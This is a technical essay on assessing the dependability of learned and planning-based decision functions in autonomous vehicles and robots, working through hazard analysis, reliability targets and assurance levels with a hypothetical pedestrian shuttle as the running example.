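# Dependability of cognitive decision techniques in autonomous cyber-physical systems

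## What is assessed, and why ordinary software assurance falls short

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, aircraft, warehouse robot or infusion pump, uses software to sense and act on the physical world. For decades engineers wrote the control rules by hand, so someone could say what the machine would do for any sensor reading, and why. Many newer systems instead use a cognitive technique, which is a method that lets software interpret a situation or choose an action through learning, reasoning or planning. The decision function is the part of the system that chooses the next action from the information available. A wrong choice can injure a passenger or a patient, so someone has to judge how far people can rely on the decision function before the system goes into service.

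That judgement belongs to dependability engineering, whose vocabulary goes back to a committee of computer scientists set up in 1980. The committee was thinking of hardware that wears out and programs that people write. Much of the difficulty described below comes from applying those concepts to behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed.

### From sensing to acting

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Automated emergency braking, the running example in *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), goes through all four. Sensors collect raw data from the road, and software turns the data into a context model of the position, outline and motion of each nearby car or cyclist. A decision module works out whether a collision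 is coming, and if so the system overrides the driver and brakes. Unnecessary braking can also cause severe harm, so the system cannot be made safe by having it brake in every uncertain case.

Cognitive techniques can enter this loop at several points. Learned classifiers usually handle understanding. For example, a neural network trained on labelled pictures converts a camera image into a statement such as "cyclist ahead, moving left". Planners handle deciding by predicting what would follow from each of several candidate actions and picking the one with the best score. A reinforcement-learned policy can do the same job without explicit look-ahead, because training by trial and error against a numerical reward has produced a function that maps situations directly to actions. An end-to-end model merges understanding and deciding in one network that takes in images and outputs steering commands,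 which leaves the assessor no intermediate representation of the road to inspect. Rueß and Burton cite Nvidia's experimental self-driving control as an example.

Learning is common in these systems but does not define them. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, classify a system as cognitive by its behaviour, regardless of the technology it uses. Explicit rules do not remove the problem either. The "expert systems" of the 1980s used rules that people had written and could read, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recall that individually reasonable rules could be inconsistent or incomplete when combined.

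Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that understanding and deciding can be hard to tell apart, and they illustrate the distinction with examples. A mobile robot uses understanding to detect an object in its path, then decides whether to slow down or steer around it. A medical device uses understanding to classify a patient's vital signs, then decides whether to increase the medication. Leaving the dose unchanged is also a decision, since delayed treatment can do harm. The distinction matters because a misunderstanding harms someone only through the action that follows. The assessor therefore judges the decision and treats everything upstream of it as a possible cause of a bad one.

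### Dependability, faults and failures

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The weight falls on "justifiably": a system that has worked so far, for reasons nobody can give, does not yet qualify. They add a second definition as a practical criterion, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes:

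- availability, or readiness for correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo modifications and repairs.

These can pull against each other. A robot that halts at every shadow is safe, more or less, and hardly ever available.

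Reliability is the probability of working correctly over a stated time or number of demands, under stated conditions. A demand is an occasion when the decision function must choose correctly for the system to stay safe. For an insulin pump, a rise in blood sugar that requires a higher infusion rate is a demand, but a single sensor reading generally is not, because one bad reading among many seldom changes what the pump does.

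The stated conditions make up the operating domain, which covers the places, weather, speeds and other users that the makers intend the system to handle by itself. Car engineers call this the "operational design domain". It has to be described carefully. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "walls" and "doors". Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent door, so the description must also mention materials. But too much detail creates too many combinations to analyse. A reliability figure holds only for the domain in which it was obtained, so a figure from dry motorways does not apply to icy villages.

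Avižienis and colleagues trace every loss of dependability through a chain of fault, error and failure. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose a programmer confuses two units in a pump's dosing formula for children. The fault lies dormant as long as the pump treats only adults. When the pump first treats a child, the fault produces a wrong dose in memory (the error), and the pump delivers that dose (the failure). In a larger system the chain continues, because one component's failure is a fault for the next component that depends on it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts definitions from another standard that partly reverse this order, so that a person's mistake is an error and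 its manifestation in the software is a fault. An assessor who reads "error" in a report therefore needs to check which definition the writer used.

A pedestrian detector trained mostly on pictures of adults in daylight may miss a child in a dark coat at dusk, even though the training program did what its programmers intended and the network's arithmetic is correct. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies the fault-error-failure chain of Avižienis and colleagues to such cases. The fault is an insufficiency in the trained model, here its poor generalisation from the training data to children at dusk. A triggering condition, the dark coat in bad light, activates the fault. The wrong output is the error, and it becomes a failure if nothing downstream catches it before the vehicle drives on.

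This works well for explaining a failure after the event, but less well for deciding whether a given model has a fault at all. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a wrong classification need not indicate a bug, because no statistical model is right every time, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) remarks that many experts would just as readily call such mistakes features of machine learning. If every miss counted as a fault, every learned component would be faulty and the term would be useless. The second definition of dependability avoids this problem because it concerns how frequent and how severe failures are. Assessing a learned component therefore depends less on any single miss than on how often it misses, in which conditions, and with what consequences.

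On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to the record reproduced by Bloomfield and Rushby, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. The lidar classification was "other" at 5.2 seconds and "vehicle" at 4.2. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds it alternated between those two labels, then changed to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the label kept changing, the object tracker never established a trajectory for her. The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software misinterpreted their data. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors, so the accident reflects a problem of design as much as of learning. They add that better methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure their behaviour either.

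### Unspecified, immature and half-informed

Conventional verification compares what a program does with what its specification requires, but no complete specification exists for a machine in a public place. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives the example of a robot that parks cars. Its designers would need to know whether it will detect a child forgotten on the back seat or a pet asleep under the next vehicle, what it should do if it does, and how it should react to a person running after it and yelling. Nobody can list all such questions before deployment, and nobody is sure of the right answer to some of them. Harel and colleagues hold that many of these problems would remain even if every open issue in machine learning were solved. Hawkins and colleagues likewise conclude that an urban street presents too many scenarios to describe exhaustively. Putzer and Wozniak point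 out that the main functional-safety standards for industry and for cars are tacitly based on a closed environment.

The techniques are also less mature than the engineering around them. Rueß and Burton list several weaknesses of neural networks. Training is a partly random search, which can leave wrong answers even for inputs from the training data. How well the trained network generalises is largely unpredictable, and a small change to an input can flip the output. Some methods guarantee stability against small changes, but Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2024 that these methods had scaled only to relatively simple systems, well short of a self-driving car's object detector. Aviation has gone furthest in fitting learned components into an existing assurance regime, but its progress is partial. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have shown that learned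 components can be compatible with the conventional process for selected uses, such as reading runway signs, up to level C, the middle of aviation's five grades of rigour.

The system never has complete information about its surroundings. Objects block the view, lens flare distorts camera images, and a manhole cover can produce a false radar echo. Rueß and Burton note that machine learning is often used because inputs are noisy and incomplete, but that it adds uncertainty of its own. The system can therefore be wrong about its surroundings, and a decision that was sensible given the available information may still cause it to hit someone.

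In *Assurance levels for decision making in autonomous intelligent systems and their safety*, Fourastier, Baron and colleagues (2020) wrote that the decision function must produce results even though the system's intelligence is partial and fragmented and its cognitive techniques are of limited maturity. One must therefore weigh the validity and scope of each result against its assumptions, the irreducible uncertainty, and the possible limits of its safety. They distinguished the dependability of the technique from the assurance level of the decision-making, meaning the grade of rigour it needs, and proposed a trustworthiness module inside the system itself. On this view, an assessment should give a limit on how often the function chooses wrongly within a stated domain and under stated assumptions, along with the confidence in that limit, rather than conclude that the software is correct.

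### Tracing, review and coverage

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, once the safety requirements are sound, conventional assurance tries to establish that the specification matches the requirements, that the implementation matches the specification, and that any part of the implementation not derived from the requirements is harmless. This requires a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work. Engineers accept the labour because testing alone cannot confirm failure rates as low as they need.

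Requirements tracing supplies much of that understanding. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, an engineer can trace each requirement down to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back up to the requirement that justifies it. This is routine for "stop the pump when there is air in the line", but it fails almost immediately for "detect pedestrians". Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that where an application needs a neural network, developers typically cannot turn the requirements into low-level ones. If they could write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, they would not need to train a network. An engineer also cannot trace any particular weight, among millions, back up to "children".

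*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report on the same break: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper also argues that trained networks violate the standard's assumption of deterministic behaviour, which seems too strong. Some models sample their outputs at random, but a classifier with frozen weights can give the same answer to the same picture every time. Its answers can still be wrong, and engineers can't use the requirement to work out beforehand which pictures it will get wrong.

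Code review is also inadequate, because the program that runs a network is short and generic. A pedestrian detector may share all of it with a program that sorts photographs of cats. The two differ in their weights, which a reviewer can print out but cannot read as an explanation of the network's decisions. The harmlessness check fails for a related reason, since nobody can identify which parts of a network the requirements did not call for.

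Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Aviation's most demanding form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome on its own. This is valuable in ordinary software because an untested branch may contain an undetected bug. But a typical neural network multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, layer after layer, so a single test image can run nearly every line of code. If each artificial neuron that switches between off and on is instead counted as a branch, a network with *n* such neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰ for a toy network with 100 of them. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) called MC/DC intractable for this reason, and *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) agreed that existing code coverage criteria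 cannot realistically apply to machine learning. Neither way of counting shows whether the tests included a particular situation, such as a child in a dark coat.

Existing software assurance methods are still useful. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that these need supplementing where machine learning does the perceiving and deciding. Putzer and Wozniak report a 2018 review of 34 software methods in the car standard ISO 26262, which found that most could apply to machine learning and that seven needed adapting. Initialising variables, for example, still applies and is worth doing because a network runs on ordinary code that can have bugs, but it will not find a gap in the training data.

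Newer guidance is designed to find such gaps more directly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tooling. It also objects that the specification assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component, a breakdown engineers often lack. The equivalent aviation standard, ED-324, was still in development in mid-2026, with a target date of December.

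### A shuttle at a crossing

A hypothetical low-speed automated shuttle illustrates these problems. It carries passengers along a route that it shares with pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that giving such a vehicle a dedicated track would remove the need for sophisticated AI perception, but this operator has no room for one. The operating domain must therefore include pedestrians, and Hawkins and colleagues, who use a shuttle bus as one of their examples, would list children and adults separately.

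The shuttle approaches a pedestrian crossing where a parked van hides part of the kerb from which someone might step out. The decision function must choose whether to yield or drive on, and each approach that requires it to make this choice correctly is one demand. The camera images show the van, an empty crossing and a strip of pavement. The classifier correctly finds no pedestrian in the images, but there may be one behind the van.

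## Finding the dangerous decisions and setting a reliability target

The shuttle's camera images are the same whether or not there is a pedestrian behind the van. Driving on is the right choice if nobody is there, but it may injure someone if a pedestrian is. An assessor therefore has to specify what is happening on the road to sort the shuttle's decisions into safe and dangerous ones. Hawkins and colleagues set out a way to do this in the SACE guidance, which they revised in July 2026. The results of this method later support the wider safety argument.

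### Understanding points and decision points

The analysis begins with an operating scenario, which describes what the system is doing, such as a robot following a planned path or a shuttle approaching a crossing. The analyst defines where the scenario starts and ends and lists the steps in between. Steps where the system must understand something are called understanding points, and each is written as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is anyone on the crossing?" Steps where it must choose are called decision points. The analyst also notes which steps bring the system into contact with something in its operating domain, including people and terrain unrelated to its task.

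For each decision point, the analyst lists the options. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, limits the options to what the system can control, such as a vehicle's speed and direction. The analyst then compares the real state of the world with the belief state, what the system takes to be true. For a single object, each state is either "present" or "absent", giving four combinations. With four options, that makes up to 16 cases, and the analyst works out what would happen in each.

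Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that may meet an object on its path. Their published extract covers nine cases:

| Object really there? | Robot believes it is there? | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
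| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | No | Change path | Not possible |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

In some of these cases the robot detects the object and hits it anyway, so a better camera would not prevent the collision. Stopping has a drawback too, since a robot standing in a corridor blocks it.

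One of Hawkins and colleagues' entries is doubtful. It rules out a change of path when the robot is unaware of the object, but allows a stop. Presumably they ruled out the change of path because the robot has no reason to go round something it has not noticed, but it has no more reason to stop. Osborne and colleagues' table treats the matching case as safe but based on a mistaken understanding. That seems better, because a robot can change path for an unrelated reason and miss the object by luck, and a tester should not count that as a success.

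The analyst can also grade how severe the harm would be. A robot that bumps into an adult may cause a bruise, while the same impact could break a small child's bones. A wet floor also makes braking less effective.

### Why the belief state drops out

The analyst writes each dangerous case as a hazardous scenario with three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision. In one scenario, the robot is following its path, an object is in the way, and the robot decides to keep its speed and direction. The scenario does not include what the robot believed. Hawkins and colleagues call belief states "merely hypothesised causes of a failure", so the two full-speed collisions in the table are one hazardous scenario with different causes.

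The shuttle shows why this is useful. In the hazardous scenario, the shuttle approaches the crossing as a pedestrian is stepping out, and it drives on. The classifier may have missed a visible pedestrian, the van may have hidden one, or the planner may have misjudged someone whom the classifier had located correctly. If the scenario included the software's belief, the analyst would need a separate entry for each cause, and safety requirements based on those entries would cover only the causes that somebody had thought of. A requirement to yield applies whatever the cause. It also lets an observer at the kerb count failures without knowing what the software believed. Engineers still need to know the cause when they look for a remedy, because a better classifier would not help if the van hid the pedestrian.

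### Omitted decisions and needless stops

This kind of analysis can only find hazards at the decision points the analyst lists. For the shuttle, the obvious decision is whether to yield or drive on, but an analyst who listed only that one would miss two others. Before it, the shuttle chooses how fast to approach a crossing with a blocked view, and if it is going too fast when someone steps out, it may have no safe option left. After yielding, it must decide when to move off, perhaps while a child is running to catch up with a parent.

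Osborne and colleagues warn that a gap in the description of the operating domain can hide critical interactions in the same way. In their study of delivery robots in a university building, blind corners posed much the same problem as the van. One resulting requirement was that the robots slow to 0.25 metres per second near such corners. The building's management system could enforce this at permanent corners, but it could not account for a bag left against a desk, so the robot itself had to detect when its range of view was shorter than usual.

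The study produced 32 safety requirements. As a check, the researchers also did a full hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "no" or "more" to every step of a process. The HAZOP ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the shorter method saves work, but weaker evidence that it finds everything, because the same researchers did both analyses from the same diagrams, for one robot system in a building they could largely control. Any decision missing from the diagrams would have been missing from both analyses. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having an independent expert review the scenarios, or simulating them to look for problems the analysts missed.

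Assessors also tend to overlook that unnecessary stops can be dangerous, because stopping is what a cautious machine does when in doubt. The robot table above, which is only an extract, has no rows for objects that the robot wrongly believes are there. Elsewhere in the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there, causing the vehicle behind to run into it. Osborne and colleagues include rows for such nonexistent objects and mark a sudden stop as potentially unsafe.

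How dangerous a needless stop is depends on the setting. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated that, for cars travelling at 130 km/h on German motorways, a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the next car was less than 20 metres behind, and they left false alarms out of their worked example. This reasoning does not apply to a shuttle with standing passengers, who can fall when it brakes hard even if nothing hits it from behind. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the two errors separately: false alarms by the speed a car loses to phantom objects, and missed objects by how hard it would have to brake for them.

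A yes-or-no belief state can also be too coarse. The shuttle may detect a pedestrian but place her a metre too far from the kerb, or underestimate her walking speed. Oboril and colleagues class these errors with missed objects because both make a dangerous situation look safe.

### The shuttle's target

A list of hazardous scenarios does not show how rarely each must occur. To find that out for the shuttle, the assessor needs some facts about its use. The fleet makes 1,000,000 crossing approaches a year, and in 1% of them it has to yield, so there are 10,000 demands. Some missed yields do no harm because the pedestrian jumps back or the shuttle passes just ahead of her, but one in ten ends in a collision. The operator will tolerate at most 0.1 collisions a year, or one every ten years. If *p* is the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the shuttle fails to yield on a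 randomly drawn demand, then

10,000 × *p* × 0.1 ≤ 0.1, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The target is therefore at most one failure per 10,000 demands, which for this fleet means one missed yield a year.

The failure rate should be calculated over only the approaches that require the shuttle to yield. These make up 1% of all approaches, so a shuttle that never yielded would still do the right thing on the other 99%. One missed yield a year is one failure per 10,000 approaches that require yielding. Dividing by all approaches gives one failure per million, which makes the same shuttle seem a hundred times more reliable.

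The target is also only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If one missed yield in five led to a collision, *p* could be no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁵. That proportion is hard to estimate because it depends on which pedestrians the shuttle fails to yield to, and they may well be the ones who appear suddenly and have no time to jump back. Doubling the size of the fleet would halve the permitted failure probability unless the operator accepted more collisions. Finally, the calculation assigns the whole allowance to missed yields. If the shuttle also braked needlessly on 1% of the other 990,000 approaches, it would make 9,900 unnecessary stops a year, and any injuries from those would need a separate allowance.

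Oboril and colleagues use a similar calculation for cars, multiplying the rate of perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision. Using recordings of German motorway traffic, they put that share at about 20% for missed vehicles ahead. To have no more than one severe collision per million hours, a car could make at most about five severe misses per million hours. The multiplication assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy rain would violate this assumption because it both hides cars and makes their drivers brake.

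### Who decides what is safe enough

The limit of 0.1 collisions a year is an input to the calculation. Whoever chooses it decides how much risk pedestrians should bear for the benefit of passengers and the operator, and an engineer has no special authority to settle that. Hawkins and colleagues do not define "sufficiently safe" in their guidance and assume that the assessor already has a definition. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British network of safety specialists, likewise makes it an objective to define acceptably safe behaviour for a given system but does not supply the definition. In Great Britain, Parliament set two general aims in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Secretary of State for Transport must turn them into safety principles and use those to decide which vehicles to authorise.

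One possible yardstick is the average human driver. Oboril and colleagues quote a German ethics commission that would license automated driving only if it promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The argument is that a vehicle safer than the average driver will reduce injuries if it replaces average driving, and waiting for a better one means more injuries in the meantime. The average driver's safety is also fairly easy to quantify. Oboril and colleagues estimate from German accident statistics that people have one severe motorway accident per 130,000 hours of driving.

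The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and it can conceal who gets hurt. A self-driving fleet could reduce injuries overall while hitting more children. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) warned the British government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences.

A stricter standard is the careful and competent human driver. The British government proposed it in a June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), arguing that it excludes the impaired and distracted drivers who lower the average. On 24 June, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026) that requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News,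 2026). China's rules, which take effect in July 2027, require manufacturers to match the safety of human drivers (The Straits Times, *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

The phrase "careful and competent" describes conduct but gives an assessor no failure rate. Participants in the British government's workshops found it somewhat ambiguous and explained it through behaviours such as anticipating hazards. The government has followed their approach in its draft principles, which list behaviours that examiners can check before a vehicle goes into service. But a shuttle could yield smoothly to 50 pedestrians in a row during such a test and still fail to yield to one in every 1,000.

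The government considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because early deployments would be too small for statistically significant results, local collision records are uneven, and collision figures would arrive too late for the authorisation decision. These are good reasons not to make a collision rate the licensing test, but engineers still need a numerical target to design to.

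An absolute limit provides such a number without reference to human drivers. Aviation uses absolute limits, which are stricter for worse outcomes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, which may occur up to once per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers can divide a limit like this among components, and it does not loosen if people start driving worse. But somebody has to justify the number, and a very strict one could keep a vehicle off the road even if it was safer than the drivers it would replace.

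Respondents to a consultation by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Great Britain, agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on how to define the standard. In a later government consultation, 56% favoured a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it.

The shuttle's limit of 0.1 collisions a year is absolute. Comparing it with human performance would require knowing how often bus drivers fail to yield at the same crossings, and collision statistics omit the times when the pedestrian jumped back. A sensible assessor would keep the absolute limit for engineering purposes and use whatever human data exist to check that it is not too lax. The assessor would also ask for separate failure figures for children and adults, because an average of 10⁻⁴ could hide a much higher figure for children. Under the British draft principles,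 automated vehicles should likewise avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

### From the system to the learned component

The people who train a vehicle's pedestrian detector cannot work out how good it has to be from a limit for the whole vehicle alone. Pai shows how to derive a component's limit, using an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Failure to warn counts as minor because the pilots are also watching for signs. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it, to derive an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the learned component misses. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

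The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and it confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If the detector misses each image with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to *k* = 12,

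where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *q* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which brings the failure probability down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So the detector may miss one image in ten, even though the component as a whole may miss only one sign in 5,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false for video. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused one miss is likely to cause the next. Pai argues that the formula is still valid for setting requirements, as long as testers do not use it to verify them. That is reasonable if they also test whether the component confirms each sign. Suppose a detector missed the same tenth of signs in every image and always detected the rest. It would meet the limit of 0.1 per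 image, but the component would fail 500 times as often as allowed. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and concedes that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### Why accuracy per image is not reliability per decision

The same problem arises at the crossing. Suppose the shuttle fails to yield if its detector misses a pedestrian in five consecutive frames. If the detector misses 5% of frames, independently of each other, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, far below the target of 10⁻⁴. Suppose another detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual coat, but detects everyone else in every frame. The shuttle's failure probability is then at least 10⁻³, ten times the target. Yet if each pedestrian appears in the same number of frames, the second detector is 99.9% accurate per frame, while the first,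 which meets the target, is only 95% accurate.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car whose perception failed in various patterns as it followed another vehicle. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car that often failed to detect the vehicle ahead could still avoid hitting it if each gap was short.

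How long a gap in detections can safely last depends on the rest of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, which remembers earlier detections, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. With a figure that small, an assessor should question the assumption of independence before concluding that the car is safe.

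The estimated collision rate can also change substantially depending on what is counted. Oboril and colleagues ran a research-grade lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They treated every frame as a new situation and calculated that a severe collision would occur about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give about 2.4 hours. They acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames produce the same error rate, although the practical difference is significant.

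*The missing link* (2021) proposes making the step from frames to decisions explicit. The assessor first describes a dangerous sequence of errors, such as repeatedly misplacing an oncoming car, which can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and an unsafe left turn. She then writes a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of that sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. The expression may differ between conditions, since a detector's errors may cluster more in fog than in sunshine. Writing it shows where the argument relies on an assumption about the frames, though it does not make them independent.

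Frame-level results still help engineers find weak spots if they separate the errors that matter from the rest. In tests on two public driving datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. They caution that their measures do not replace testing in which the vehicle reacts to what it perceives.

The assessor should therefore count the pedestrians the shuttle failed to yield to. That count includes anyone who steps out from behind the van. A frame-level score may leave them out until they appear, because people who label test images usually mark only the pedestrians they can see.

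## Judging how mature a technique is and how much assurance it needs

The shuttle must meet its target of one failure per 10,000 demands whether it runs hand-written rules or a neural network, but this is much harder to show with some techniques. An assessor needs to know how well engineers understand the technique and how much evidence its role requires. Suppliers tend to treat these as one question, for example when they offer years of sales as proof that a detector is good enough for a driverless vehicle. Fourastier and colleagues kept them separate. A thoroughly understood brake controller still needs far more assurance than a poorly understood network that picks music for the shuttle's passengers.

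### Readiness levels

Engineers usually grade maturity by technology readiness level (TRL). According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, agency researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first scale in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s. At TRL 1, a finding from basic research is starting to move towards practical use. At TRL 9, the technology works as part of a complete system in operation, as fuel cells did on NASA's spacecraft. A proposed major improvement to those fuel cells would start at TRL 1, while the old design would stay at TRL 9.

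The scale suits learned components less well. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, review the main objection, that AI systems are sensitive to differences between their training data and the data they receive in use. A system that passed its laboratory tests may therefore get worse unpredictably once deployed.

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale to deal with this. The adapted version has ten levels, and a review panel decides whether the work may move up.

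| Level | What the team must have done |
|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Stated the idea, its mathematics and the data it would need |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tested the model in simulated conditions close to the real ones, and written requirements with a way to check each |
| 3. System development | Rebuilt the code as a documented, tested prototype |
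| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstrated the model on real, representative data from the intended application |
| 5. Capability | Made the model a module of a larger application, and widened the team beyond its researchers |
| 6. Application development | Brought the code up to product quality and checked how the model copes with changes in the data |
| 7. Integration | Connected the model to the production system and tested the critical scenarios for this use |
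| 8. Mission-ready | Shown that the final system works under expected conditions |
| 9. Deployment | Put the system into service, with monitoring for changes in data and performance |

A detector trained on public street photographs cannot pass Level 4 until the team has tried it on images from the shuttle's own route. At Level 8, Lavin and colleagues recommend running the model in shadow mode, where it processes live data but controls nothing. A system ranks only as high as its lowest part, so a detector with years of service in cars does not raise the level of a shuttle whose planner is a prototype. After any change to a deployed component, the team returns to Level 7 or earlier. Lavin and colleagues add that teams without such a process commonly skip the middle levels and go straight to deployment.

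The use cases illustrating the framework range from physics research to medical diagnosis. They show that teams can follow the framework, but not how many failures it prevents.

The levels also leave out several things an assessor needs, including a failure rate. Level 8 involves checking every requirement, but that covers the 10⁻⁴ figure only if somebody wrote it into the requirements. A shuttle that failed to yield once in 1,000 demands could still be at Level 9 and have excellent monitoring.

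A readiness level also means little without a stated scope. Vasquez and colleagues discuss a European Commission finding that only narrow applications of AI reach high readiness. Under their rule, a claim broader than its evidence gets the lower level that the evidence supports. A detector that has served for years on a dry campus might be at Level 9 there but only at Level 4 for a city in winter. Vasquez and colleagues also describe case studies in which commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on a scale that set minimum standards for areas such as data and governance.

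Assessors also need a rule for missing evidence. Vasquez and colleagues' automatic classifier treats an unmentioned topic, such as data quality, as neutral. That may be reasonable for sorting short project descriptions, but it is too lenient for a safety assessment. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* graded studies of brain-stimulation devices and assigned the lower of two levels when a study reported too little to decide between them. An assessor of the shuttle should do the same.

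Readiness measures what people have done with a technique, and a fleet can operate for years without anyone being able to explain its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that people must understand a system before they can be confident in it.

### Assurance levels

An assurance level, or grade of rigour, depends on how much harm a function's failure could do, so the analyst can set it before anyone has chosen a technique. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises the procedure in the car standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure) and how easily people can avoid the harm (controllability). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigour and independent checking.

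Hitting a pedestrian could be fatal, so the shuttle's hazard gets the top severity rating, S3. The shuttle meets a pedestrian it needs to yield to on most working days, so the top exposure rating, E4, is reasonable. Controllability covers the ability of other road users, as well as drivers, to avoid harm, and pedestrians avoid a collision in nine out of ten missed yields. This just meets the threshold for the middle rating, C2, which requires that at least 90% of people can avoid harm. S3, E4 and C2 give ASIL C. If one missed yield in five ended in a collision, the controllability rating would be C3 and the result would be ASIL D. The assessor's uncertain estimate of that proportion therefore affects both the reliability target and the assurance level.

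Aircraft engineers grade software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work.

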